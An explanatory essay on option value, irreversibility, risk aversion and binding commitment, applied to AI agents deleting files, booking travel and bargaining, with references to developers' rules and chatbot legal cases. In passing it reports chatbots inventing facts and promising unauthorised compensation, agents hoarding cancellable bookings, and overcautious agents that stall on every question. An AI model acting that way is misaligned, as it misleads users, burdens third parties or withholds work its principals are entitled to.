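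Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, redefined irreversible capital and irreversible gases, and allowed emissions to affect the chance of a catastrophe. Contrary to earlier studies, they found that the irreversibility of the gases mattered more than that of the investment. So the climate models do not agree on which irreversibility matters more. An agent's designer can still learn from them that waiting is itself an action with consequences, some of them permanent.

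Suppose an agent discovers that a customer database is open to the public. Deleting the exposed copy might destroy the only record of some orders. Leaving the database open overnight while the agent waits for an answer lets strangers download it, which can't be undone. The agent may be able to avoid both losses by closing public access, which an administrator can restore in the morning. But this would still disrupt any legitimate service that depends on the access.

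More often, waiting just risks losing an opportunity, such as a cheap fare, especially if rivals want it too. The file example needs only one change to cover this. Suppose that the gain of 10 from deleting the files comes from a discount on a smaller storage plan, and that the supplier withdraws the offer during the month with probability *s*. If that happens, deleting the files brings no gain and the agent leaves them alone. If every need for the files surfaces in time, quarantining them is worth

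0.95 × 10 × (1 − s) − 1 = 8.5 − 9.5s.

Deleting them now is still worth 4.5, so waiting is better only while *s* is below 4/9.5, or about 0.42. If only 60% of needs become known in time, the limit drops to about 0.27. An agent that waits for weak information should therefore tolerate less risk of losing the opportunity.

Sometimes the agent can buy the time it needs. If *s* is 0.5, quarantine is worth only 3.75 and the agent should delete the files now. But if the supplier agrees to keep the offer open for the month, quarantine is worth 8.5 again, so the agent should pay up to 4 for that promise. Travellers do the same when they pay an airline to hold a fare.

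### When only acting brings the information

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information. For example, an oil company probably has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off the California coast is worth exploiting. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for waiting does not apply to such a company, since its need to learn is a reason to do some drilling.

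They doubt, however, that this is usual. People mostly want to know what they would lose by developing a wild area, and biologists can study its plants without anyone clearing it. Even where learning requires some development, the right amount depends on how much it takes to get an answer. If the smallest test reveals everything, there is no reason to run a larger one.

*Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) instead assumes that the chance of getting information rises in proportion to the share of the resource that the planner develops, though information may also arrive by itself. Its "testing value" is the extra expected benefit of being able to learn through development.

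A planner who can test by clearing part of a forest may preserve more or less of it than one who can only wait for news. Suppose preserving the forest is equally likely to prove worth 1 or to cause a loss of more than 1. Information arrives by itself with probability ½, and clearing the whole forest would raise that probability by ⅓. If preserving the forest through the first period costs 0.2, the planner who can only wait should preserve all of it, while the one who can also test should clear 35%. If the cost is 0.3, the planner who can only wait should clear everything at once, but by Attanasi and Montesano's formula the one who can test should still preserve 35%. Testing replaces an all-or-nothing decision with a partial one, which is more cautious only if the planner would otherwise have cleared everything.

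Agents face dependent learning whenever the outcome depends on how other people or systems react. For example, rereading a draft email will not show an agent that a link in it fails on customers' phones. Suppose that an email to 20,000 customers has a 5% chance of containing such a fault, and that sending it to 200 of them first would reveal the fault 80% of the time. If there is a fault, it will certainly harm the 1% of customers in the trial, but it will harm the other 99% only if the trial misses it, so the expected harm is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208 of the full harm. The trial email cannot be unsent, but it cuts the expected harm by almost four-fifths, while holding the draft for a week would not reduce it at all.

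If several experiments would teach the same thing, the agent should prefer one whose effects it can still correct. van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, apply this to someone who is unsure whether human emissions cause global warming. Either a sharp rise or a sharp fall in emissions would help settle the question. But if a rise shows that emissions are to blame, nobody can remove the extra gas, so the discovery comes too late to be fully useful. If emissions are cut instead, people can always increase them later. van Wijnbergen and Willems conclude that even a sceptic should favour cutting emissions, purely as an experiment.

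*Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares three options for a company considering an AI system: deploying it fully, running a pilot, or waiting for better models. Full deployment has a sunk cost, and the installed system benefits from only a fraction of later improvements in AI. A pilot costs less, and the company learns how to use AI while remaining free to deploy or abandon the project later. With illustrative numbers, the options compare as follows.

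| Expected quality of future AI (today's = 1) | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Waiting is never the best option in these four cases. When the installed system benefits little from AI progress, faster progress makes the pilot much more attractive but deployment only slightly more so. Greater uncertainty about future AI, with the average unchanged, raises the value of piloting and waiting but doesn't change the value of deployment. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, so a polished demonstration that leaves the company with no lasting skill is no better than waiting.

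In the model, the company gains only skill from a pilot, and the amount is fixed in advance, so it never discovers that the project was a bad idea. Allowing for such discoveries would strengthen the case for pilots.

Societies face a similar choice about how fast to adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual when society can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators discover harms only through real use, adoption should generally be faster, especially if society can reverse it. Reversibility favours acting here because society can learn from a step and still undo it. An AI agent can likewise move old files into quarantine to learn whether they are still needed.

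### When there is nothing to learn

If no information is coming, quasi-option value is zero. In Attanasi and Montesano's model, the value of waiting shrinks as information becomes less likely to arrive by itself, and disappears when that probability reaches zero. A planner can still have reasons to delay. In the version of Saphores and Carr's model without randomness, postponing an expensive cleanup can be worthwhile while the stock of pollutant is low and rising. But this concerns only timing, and the planner could set the cleanup date in advance.

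Fisher and Hanemann warn against estimating quasi-option value separately and adding it to the other benefits. It emerges from an analysis that already accounts for what people will learn and what they could then do differently. An agent that gives every reversible option the same fixed bonus makes this mistake, and will sometimes give up other benefits for a delay in which it learns nothing.

Agents can easily confuse information that has yet to arrive with information that they have not looked up. If a contract sets how long the office must keep its 2019 invoices, waiting a month will not change that period, so the agent should read the contract before deleting anything. If the contract permits deletion and nothing else is in doubt, quarantining the invoices for a month only adds to the storage bill.

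## Expecting to learn and disliking risk as separate reasons for caution

An agent with nothing left to learn may still have a reason not to delete files. If one large loss would hurt the office far more than many small gains would help it, the agent might rightly turn down a deletion even when deleting has the better average outcome. This preference for a safer option over one that is better on average is called risk aversion. Risk aversion and waiting to learn both lead the agent to keep the files at first. But an agent waiting for information will act once the information arrives or clearly isn't coming, while a risk-averse agent with no information on the way may never act.

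### Two meanings of option value

Economists have used the term "option value" for both ideas. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) reports that Burton Weisbrod introduced the term in 1964, ten years before Arrow and Fisher's paper. He meant the value, beyond a good's expected value in use, that people place on keeping it available when they are unsure about future demand or supply. Later research traced this additional value to risk aversion.

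Suppose visiting a park next year is worth 100 to someone, and there is an even chance the park will close before then. A guarantee that it stays open is worth 50 on average, and a risk-neutral visitor would pay no more than that. A risk-averse visitor might pay 62. The extra 12 is an option value in Weisbrod's sense, and it resembles the amount people pay an insurer above their expected losses. This value exists even if the visitor learns nothing.

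Quasi-option value arises even for a risk-neutral planner, and it depends on how good the coming information will be. In Graham-Tomasi's example, the mere prospect of better research into the value of tropical rainforests should lead people to conserve more of them now, even though the research may find that they are worth less than people think. Such research would not help the visitor, whose problem is that the park may close.

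### The files when nobody will learn anything

In the file example, deleting gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 with probability 0.05, in units of $10. One common way to represent risk aversion is exponential utility, which replaces each gain or loss x with

u(x) = (1 − e⁻ᵃˣ)/a.

The risk coefficient *a* sets how strongly the formula shrinks gains and enlarges losses. As *a* approaches zero, u(x) approaches x and the agent becomes risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount the agent would consider just as good, which here is −(1/a) × ln E[e⁻ᵃˣ]. Leaving the files alone is worth 0, so the agent deletes them only if the certainty equivalent of deleting them is positive.

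| Risk coefficient | Gain of 10 counts as | Loss of 100 counts as | Certainty equivalent of deleting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 10 | −100 | 4.5 | Delete |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | −172 | 0.45 | Delete |
| 0.02 | 9.1 | −319 | −6.87 | Leave alone |

The choice changes at a coefficient of about 0.0108.

None of these agents gains by waiting. If a month in quarantine lowers the payoff by 1 and reveals nothing, deleting the files afterwards is worth exactly 1 less in each row. The risk-neutral agent and the agent with a coefficient of 0.01 should therefore delete at once. The agent with a coefficient of 0.02 should leave the files where they are, and it will have the same reason to do so every later month.

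If every need for the files surfaces within the month, then quarantining them and deleting whatever nobody asks for is worth 8.45 to the most risk-averse agent, nearly as much as the 8.5 it is worth to the risk-neutral one. The most risk-averse agent would never delete the files without first waiting to see whether anyone needs them, but it will delete them after the month if nobody has asked for them.

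The two motives also interact. The risk-neutral agent should choose quarantine if the chance *q* that a need surfaces in time is above 0.2. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.12, because the agent would otherwise delete the files at once and will give up more to avoid the large loss. With a coefficient of 0.02, the threshold rises to about 0.52, because the agent would otherwise leave the files alone and needs good information before it will risk deleting them.

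### Telling the motives apart

A designer who sees an agent hold back can find out why by changing the situation.

The simplest change is to remove the expected information, for example by telling the agent that nobody will use the drive during the month. An agent that was waiting to learn should now delete the files, while one that was avoiding risk should still refuse. The test can mislead if the agent overestimates the chance of a mistake, because a risk-neutral agent that puts it at 10% instead of 5% will also refuse. The designer therefore needs to state the probabilities or ask the agent for its own estimates.

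Insuring against the loss also separates the two motives. Suppose an insurer offers to cover any loss from the deletion for a premium of 5, which is the average loss. If no new information is coming, the risk-averse agent with a coefficient of 0.02 should buy the policy and delete the files, since insured deletion is worth 4.45 to it. It would pay up to 9.45 for the policy. A risk-neutral agent that expects to learn of any need for the files within the month should decline the policy and choose quarantine, which is worth 8.5 to it, compared with 4.5 for insured deletion.

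The agent has to be free to decline the insurance, though. If somebody has already paid the premium, a quarantine saves only the insurer's money, so even the risk-neutral agent will delete at once if it considers only its principal's costs. Insurance also pays out money, which may be a poor substitute for a colleague's lost work.

Pooling many small, independent risks has a similar effect. A thousand deletions like this one gain 4,500 on average, with a standard deviation of about 760, and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of losing money overall. Someone who cares about the total therefore has almost no risk left to avoid. Pooling doesn't weaken the case for learning, since quarantining everything would raise the average total to 8,500 if every need surfaced in time.

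An agent with exponential utility that rejects one gamble will also reject a thousand like it. If its risk-aversion coefficient stays at 0.02, a thousand independent deletions have a certainty equivalent a thousand times that of one, or about −6,870. The agent would turn down an almost certain overall gain because the formula puts enormous weight on extremely unlikely disasters. This is a good reason not to build a fixed coefficient into an agent that will work at very different scales.

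Sharing the outcome does help. If two users with coefficients of 0.02 split the result of one deletion evenly, the effect is the same as lowering each user's coefficient to 0.01, and both should then agree to the deletion.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

A company that runs an agent on ten thousand office drives can pool risks that a manager with one drive can't, so the two may want the same agent to behave differently.

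In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent stands in for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once, and calls this the moral proxy problem. Designers usually build agents to maximise the expected value of an objective function, a formula that scores how well an outcome meets the agent's goals. Thoma points out that this makes the agent risk-neutral about those goals, although many people are not.

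In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral system takes the gamble, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects that many people would choose the certain rescue even after reflection, and considers this neither irrational nor immoral. The point is clearer if the chance of saving three is only 34%. Risk neutrality still requires the gamble, because it saves an average of 1.02 people.

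Thoma argues that agents standing in for users should be able to share the users' aversion to risk. A designer, however, should consider all the choices together, and risk neutrality almost certainly gives better results in total. If each of a thousand independent rescues offers a choice between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving three, always gambling saves about 1,500 people instead of 1,000. When the gamble's advantage is small, it takes far more rescues to be almost certain of a better total. With a 34% chance of saving three, there is still about one chance in three that always gambling saves fewer people over a thousand rescues.

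People reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, so letting users decide how much risk their own agents take avoids imposing one view on everybody. It also avoids holding users responsible for a choice that they did not control and that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of people, which seems unfair. But Thoma notes that leaving such settings to users can make everyone worse off when agents interact. For example, each driver might pick a selfish setting for a self-driving car, though all of them would prefer that everyone had picked a considerate one.

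How cautious the agent should be with the office files depends on who bears the losses. If the company compensates any office whose work it destroys, it has a good case for setting the agent close to risk-neutral. If it doesn't, about 5% of the offices will suffer a large loss, and the gains elsewhere will not help them. The company should then take the manager's aversion to risk into account, even if its total looks excellent.

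The company's risks may also be less independent than they seem. Ten thousand copies of one model may all misread the word "old" in the same way. If there is a 5% chance of a misreading that ruins every deletion, running more copies increases the possible loss without making it less likely.

### Does risk aversion change what learning recommends?

In the file example, risk aversion changed how much the agent would give up in order to learn, but better information never made immediate deletion more attractive. This holds for any all-or-nothing choice, whatever the agent's attitude to risk. Economists disagree about whether it also holds for choices of degree, such as how much to save or how much of a forest to clear.

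Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich tied the irreversibility effect to attitudes to risk in a paper published in 2000. As Narain and colleagues report, they showed that for small risks, or for an unknown with only two possible values, the answer depends on whether

−u‴/u″ > 2 × (−u″/u′).

The primes mark successive derivatives of the utility function u. The left side is absolute prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty about the future leads someone to hold something in reserve. The expression in brackets on the right is absolute risk aversion. If prudence is more than twice risk aversion, the prospect of learning more is a reason to take a smaller irreversible step today. Gollier and his co-authors concluded that it is a reason to take a larger one if prudence is less than twice risk aversion.

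Many ordinary utility functions fail this condition. With exponential utility, prudence and risk aversion both equal *a*, so prudence is never more than twice risk aversion. Another common form assumes constant relative risk aversion, meaning that a person's wealth does not affect their willingness to gamble a given share of it. This form meets the condition only if the coefficient is below 1.

Charles Kolstad argued in 1996 that risk aversion and the irreversibility effect are separable, and Narain and colleagues agree with him. They first object that Gollier and colleagues relied on Epstein's condition, which is not a necessary one.

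They also suspected that some effects attributed to risk aversion under the usual utility functions had another cause. In the standard model with constant relative risk aversion, one number determines both how much a person dislikes risk and how unwilling they are to move consumption from one year to another. In this model, someone who strongly dislikes gambles must also strongly prefer steady consumption, even though these are different preferences.

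Narain and colleagues therefore returned to Epstein's savings example, using a more general kind of preference that measures risk aversion separately from willingness to substitute consumption between periods. They computed the best first-period savings with perfect learning and with no learning, across a wide range of values for both traits. When people were willing to substitute, the prospect of learning never reduced savings, however risk-averse they were. When people were reluctant to substitute, learning could reduce savings at both low and high levels of risk aversion, so the exception came from the wish for steady consumption.

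These simulations cover only one savings problem, so they don't prove that the two are separable everywhere, but they show that the standard model can't settle the question, because it ties the two traits together. For most agent tasks, the wish for steady consumption hardly matters. An office manager, for example, wants the total cost of storage and lost files to be low and doesn't much care whether it is the same every month.

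### The reasons behind developers' rules

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added its main rules on irreversible actions to the Model Spec in September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT Agent. The notes for the August 2026 update list no change to these rules beyond unspecified small edits. Both OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's give more than one reason for caution.

Many of these precautions are meant to give a person time to notice a mistake. Before an irreversible step, OpenAI suggests that the assistant back up the current state, do a successful dry run, record what it has done and how to reverse it, and make its work easy for authorised people to monitor and interrupt. Archiving promotional emails instead of deleting them serves the same purpose. A risk-neutral principal would want all of these precautions whenever they prevent more loss than they cause.

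*Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly explains that Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions because some gaps in a plan concern preferences or intentions that only the user can settle. The company builds training scenarios with ambiguous instructions and rewards the model for pausing instead of assuming. It also accepts that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. This is consistent with an agent that asks when there is more to learn, although complex tasks may also be riskier.

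The same page quotes the constitution as favouring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Raising concerns and seeking clarification can produce an answer that changes what the agent does. Declining to proceed makes sense even if no answer is coming, so the reason for it could also be risk aversion, or that the action looks bad on average.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, has a sample instruction that encourages Claude to take local, reversible actions freely but to ask before doing anything destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. It also warns against discarding unfamiliar files that may be somebody's unfinished work. Asking could reveal whose files they are.

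Other rules are about lowering risk. OpenAI wants its models to minimise the chance of "bad surprises", meaning unexpected and lasting harm that the user may not have meant to allow. When the user's preferred trade-off is unclear, the assistant should choose something acceptable across all plausible scenarios and avoid significant risks that nobody has approved. Neither rule depends on anyone learning more later. Both can favour an option with a lower average payoff because its worst outcomes are milder or less likely. OpenAI also tells its models to default to inaction when two of its highest-level principles conflict, which lowers risk only if doing nothing is safe.

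One OpenAI rule fits neither reason neatly. If the user's goals are unclear, an agent should err on the side of caution by "minimizing expected irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". An expected cost is an average, so the rule doesn't require risk aversion. But taken literally, it leaves out the benefits of acting, so an agent could follow it perfectly by doing nothing. It is more useful as a reminder to count costs that can't be corrected later. The constitution's distinction between bad and unrecoverable situations is also compatible with risk neutrality, since a risk-neutral agent also has to estimate how large a loss would be.

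Disliking risk can be a reason for caution even when expecting to learn is not, as with payments. Anthropic recommends an instruction that tells Claude never to send a payment itself, "even when a person says they have checked and approved it". Claude should prepare the request and leave a person to release the money. For most other risky actions, the sample instruction lets Claude go ahead once the user says yes. Because the user's answer doesn't change what Claude may do with payments, the rule can't be there to help Claude learn. It limits the damage that a mistaken or deceived agent can do and gives the person who releases the money a last chance to check. If a business wants its agent to send payments, Anthropic advises leaving out that part of the instruction and having a person approve each payment.

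A principal can also state how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI requires the assistant and the user to share an understanding of the assistant's scope, including how much time and money it may spend and when it must stop for approval. In its example of a business trip to London, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline and asks the user to confirm both before it books anything. A spending limit caps the possible loss even if nobody learns anything more, while the confirmation lets the user correct the plan before the assistant pays for a flight.

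## When binding commitment is worth more than flexibility

If the assistant buys a ticket that the traveller can't cancel, the traveller loses some freedom, but the airline gains a sale it can count on and may charge less in return. In the models of forests and old files, an extra option can never hurt, because the decision-maker can ignore it. Those models leave out other parties, whose response to an option can hurt the person who holds it, as when an airline charges more for a ticket that can be cancelled.

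### How losing an option can help

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. Suppose it is worth $15,000 to the seller, and they are arguing over whether the price should be $16,000 or $19,000. The table shows their gains in thousands of dollars, with the buyer's first.

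| | Seller accepts $16,000 | Seller insists on $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer insists on $16,000 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Buyer accepts $19,000 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

If both give way, they still haven't agreed on a price, so that counts as no sale too.

The buyer can say that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller has little reason to believe it, because the buyer would still be better off paying $19,000 than walking away. A seller who expects the buyer to give in should insist on $19,000.

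Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $19,000 would now bring the buyer 1 − 5 = −4, which is worse than no sale, so the bottom row is no longer a real option. The seller gets 1 by accepting $16,000 and 0 by refusing, so the seller accepts. The buyer gains 4 instead of 1 because the bet made one of the buyer's own options worse.

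The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet and hasn't already made a similar one. If both sides commit, there is no sale. Schelling points out that this can easily happen when people bargain by letter, because each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. The bet must also be hard to cancel, or the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer.

An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In one of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. An AI agent with a spending limit could bargain this way if the seller can verify the limit and believes nobody will raise it. If the agent can get a higher limit by messaging its principal, the seller should hold out for more.

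The buyer's gain from the bet comes at the seller's expense, but other commitments help both sides. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders would have little reason to trust its promise to repay.

### Committing before a rival does

A firm can also commit by spending money that it can't get back. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979; published as an article in 1980) considers an established firm that acts before a possible rival decides whether to enter its market. In a made-up example, the established firm earns 10 if it stays alone, and each firm earns 4 if the rival enters and they share the market. If the established firm instead responds to entry by raising its output and driving down the price, it earns 2 and the rival loses 1.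 The rival should enter, because the established firm will then do better by sharing.

Suppose the established firm first spends 3 on extra machinery that is useful only for producing at the higher level. Fighting still brings 2, because that figure already includes the cost of the machinery, but sharing now brings only 4 − 3 = 1. The rival can see that the firm would fight, so it stays out, and the firm earns 10 − 3 = 7 instead of 4. If the firm could return the machinery for a full refund, it would do so when the rival arrived and then share the market. The rival would know this and enter.

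Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, objects that models of this kind assume the market never changes. If demand grows or machines wear out, the firms keep competing over future investments. A smaller firm then has a reason to invest early, which makes it unprofitable for the leader to try to shut it out. Novy-Marx accepts that moving first can bring other advantages, such as a large user base for a product that becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

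Competition also weakens the case for waiting to learn. A firm with no rivals can afford to delay until a project looks very profitable. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, finds that competition "drastically erodes" the value of this option, so that firms invest when the net present value is barely above zero. In Novy-Marx's restatement, a firm with market share *s* waits until the price of its product reaches

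1/(1 − γs)

times the level at which perfectly competitive firms would invest. Here γ measures how strongly extra supply lowers the price. If γ is 0.5, a monopolist waits for twice the competitive level. With two equal firms, each waits for 1.33 times that level, and with ten, 1.05 times.

These figures assume that firms fix their investment plans at the start and stick to them whatever their rivals do. Back and Paulsen's *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games* (2009) shows that if firms can react, each can gain by investing a little sooner and taking the others' opportunities. They find an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing. Novy-Marx finds several more, including one with the same investment as in Grenadier's and one in which the firms wait as a monopolist would. So the loss from competition depends on how rivals respond, which an agent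 bidding for the last flat in a building may not know. Rivals are a reason for it to buy sooner, but only if the flat is worth buying.

### What the other side pays for reliability

Most agents will meet the choice between flexibility and commitment in ordinary purchases. Suppose an agent can book a flight for $350 with no refund, or for $500 with a full refund. If *p* is the chance that the traveller cancels, the refundable ticket costs 500 × (1 − p) on average. The two tickets cost the same when

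p = 1 − 350/500 = 0.3.

The agent should therefore buy the cheaper ticket if the chance of cancelling is below 30%.

| Chance of cancelling | Average cost of refundable ticket | Cost of non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $350 |
| 30% | $350 | $350 |
| 50% | $250 | $350 |

This is the general rule for paying to keep an undo available, with $500 as the loss avoided and $150 as the cost. As before, the undo has to work. If the agent sometimes misses the deadline and the traveller gets the refund only three times out of four, the refundable ticket is worth buying only if the chance of cancelling exceeds 40%.

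If the airline can't resell an empty seat, the average costs in the table are also its average revenues. A traveller with a 50% chance of cancelling saves $100 on average by choosing the refundable ticket, and the airline receives $100 less, because the refund shifts the risk of cancellation to the airline. People who expect to cancel are the most likely to choose refundable tickets, so the airline has to price those tickets for them. A traveller who almost never cancels can avoid paying for other people's cancellations by giving up the right to a refund.

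A deposit can save a deal that would otherwise fall through. Suppose an office will pay a caterer $1,000 for a lunch that is worth $1,300 to it, but has a 50% chance of cancelling after the caterer has spent $600 on food. With free cancellation, the caterer expects to lose 600 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $100 and should refuse. If the office pays $250 of the price as a non-refundable deposit, the caterer and the office each expect to gain $25. To offer free cancellation, the caterer would have to charge at least $1,200.

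The same applies when the agent is selling. A builder who bids for a job based on a supplier's quote has to buy elsewhere if the supplier withdraws it. If there is a 20% chance of that and buying elsewhere would cost $50,000, a revocable quote has to be as low as $38,750 to be as attractive as a firm quote of $41,000, since 0.8 × 38,750 + 0.2 × 50,000 = 41,000. An agent that insists on being able to withdraw its offers will get worse prices for its principal.

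Agents could make this problem worse for sellers. Few people would bother to reserve ten refundable hotel rooms and cancel nine, but an agent can do it in seconds. The traveller can undo every reservation, but the hotel turns away other guests and may end up with empty rooms. If many agents did this, hotels would have good reason to demand deposits, and travellers would lose the flexibility their agents were trying to preserve.

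### When an agent's word binds its principal

A commitment is useful to the other side only if they can hold somebody to it. Under US agency law, this usually depends on the agent's authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's article *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a principal gives actual authority by telling the agent it may act, for instance through instructions or permission settings. Authority can also follow from the nature of the task, or from repeatedly letting the agent do similar things. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has permission.

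*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on chatbots in customer service, applies the doctrine of apparent authority to a business whose chatbot promises something its instructions don't allow. Apparent authority depends on what the business led customers to believe, so a private instruction to the chatbot may not protect the business. According to *Delegating to Machines*, a presentation on AI agents and the law, the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also recognises contracts formed by electronic agents even if no human was aware of them.

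The best-known case about a chatbot's promise, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was decided under a different rule. It was a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot said that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and asked for a partial refund, which Air Canada denied.

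The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal did not decide whether the chatbot had authority to make a contract. The case also illustrates hidden irreversibility, since Moffatt paid the full fare believing that part of it was recoverable.

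A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. The news outlet Sixth Tone reports that a user named Liang asked an AI system about a university in June 2025 and it invented a campus. When Liang challenged it, the system promised compensation if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there and lost. The court held that an AI system can't make a legally binding declaration by itself, and that the developer hadn't authorised this one to make one on the company's behalf. The law firm Gowling WLG says that the promised sum was 100,000 yuan and that the judgment is final. The two cases come from different legal systems. A customer also has more reason to trust an airline's chatbot about the airline's own fares than to trust a general-purpose chatbot that offers to pay for its mistakes.

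In August 2026, a US federal appeals court reversed an order that would have barred Perplexity's shopping agent from using customers' Amazon accounts. Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. The case was about laws against unauthorised computer access and had not reached a final judgment, so it doesn't settle who must honour an agent's purchases.

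In common-law countries, someone who makes an offer can usually withdraw it until the other side accepts, even after promising to keep it open, unless the other side gave something in return for that promise. The US Uniform Commercial Code makes an exception for firm offers, in which a merchant promises in a signed document to keep an offer to buy or sell goods open. The merchant can't withdraw a firm offer during the stated time, up to three months. An agent that sends one gives up its principal's freedom to withdraw, and should get something in return.

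Consumer law often favors flexibility by giving buyers a right to undo a purchase. In the European Union, a consumer who buys something online generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. The seller bears much of the risk and can recover the cost by raising prices for everyone. The right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates, which sellers may be unable to resell at short notice. It also doesn't cover businesses, so an agent may be able to undo a purchase made for a consumer but not the same purchase made for a company.

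### When to keep a plan that others rely on

People can come to rely on an agent's plan even if the agent has signed nothing. Suppose an agent is organising a conference and the venue cancels. The agent can find a similar hall for the same day, draw up a new plan, or abandon the conference. The best new plan might move the conference to another city and week, but the speakers have already booked their trains based on the original plan.

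Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, gives a mathematical model of this choice. Let *n* be the number of actions left in the plan, and *d* the share of them that are broken or depend on something broken. The three options are worth:

- Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × n × δ_R(d)
- Replan: V − c_P − σ × n × δ_P
- Abandon: W

*V* is the value of completing the best new plan, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is. The *c* terms measure the effort of working out each revision, and the δ terms measure how much of the old plan it changes, per action. *W* is what the agent can get by giving up or passing the task to a person. The stability price σ is the burden each change places on people who relied on the old plan.

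Repair takes more effort and works less well as the damage spreads, so the agent should repair the plan up to some threshold and replan beyond it. If a new plan would be worth less than *W*, the agent should keep repairing until repair is also worth less than *W*, then abandon the goal. With Tewari's baseline figures for a plan of 30 actions, the threshold is about 32% damage when nobody relies on the plan (σ = 0) and about 65% when σ is 0.25. When σ is above about 0.67, repairing is better than replanning at any level of damage.

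The structure of a plan affects how many actions a failure disrupts. If each of the 30 actions depends on the one before, a failure at a random step forces the agent to recheck 15.5 actions on average, counting the failed one. With three independent chains of ten, the average is 5.5. An agent can therefore make its commitments easier to keep by making fewer steps depend on one another.

Tewari also proves that as the effort of replanning falls to zero, other people's reliance on a damaged plan becomes the only reason to keep it when a better one is available. This could matter a lot for agents based on language models, which can write a new plan with little effort. An agent that ignores this reliance may keep switching to slightly better plans, forcing other people to keep changing arrangements such as train bookings.

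Tewari checked the model's mathematics on thousands of simulated cases but didn't test it with working agents. The paper cites Yuan and colleagues' benchmark of travel-planning agents, in which no strategy was always best. Repair kept 86–92% of the original itinerary, compared with 57–65% for full replanning. This fits the assumption that repair changes less, but it doesn't show how to set σ, which the model takes as given. The model also leaves out how other people would respond to an agent known for keeping its plans, so it doesn't capture the bargaining advantage that Schelling described. Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses that he may hold investments whose value the paper's themes could affect.

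### Authority within limits

An agent may make the wrong binding commitment because it misreads a date, or because a dishonest seller persuades it to pay a deposit for a flat that doesn't exist. Suppose the traveller has a 20% chance of cancelling and the agent has an independent 5% chance of booking the wrong day. The chance that the booking will need to be undone is 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%, so the non-refundable ticket is still better. If the agent gets the day wrong 15% of the time, that chance rises to 32% and the refundable ticket is better. A less reliable agent should therefore pay more often for the right to cancel.

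The principal can also authorise commitments within limits. A manager might let the agent buy non-refundable tickets up to $400 from a list of airlines, but require it to ask before paying any deposit to a new supplier. This keeps most of the discounts while capping the loss from each mistake. The manager should also limit the total, since an agent that makes the same $400 mistake fifty times loses $20,000. Having a person approve every purchase would be safer, but it takes up the manager's time, and a faster buyer might get the deal first.

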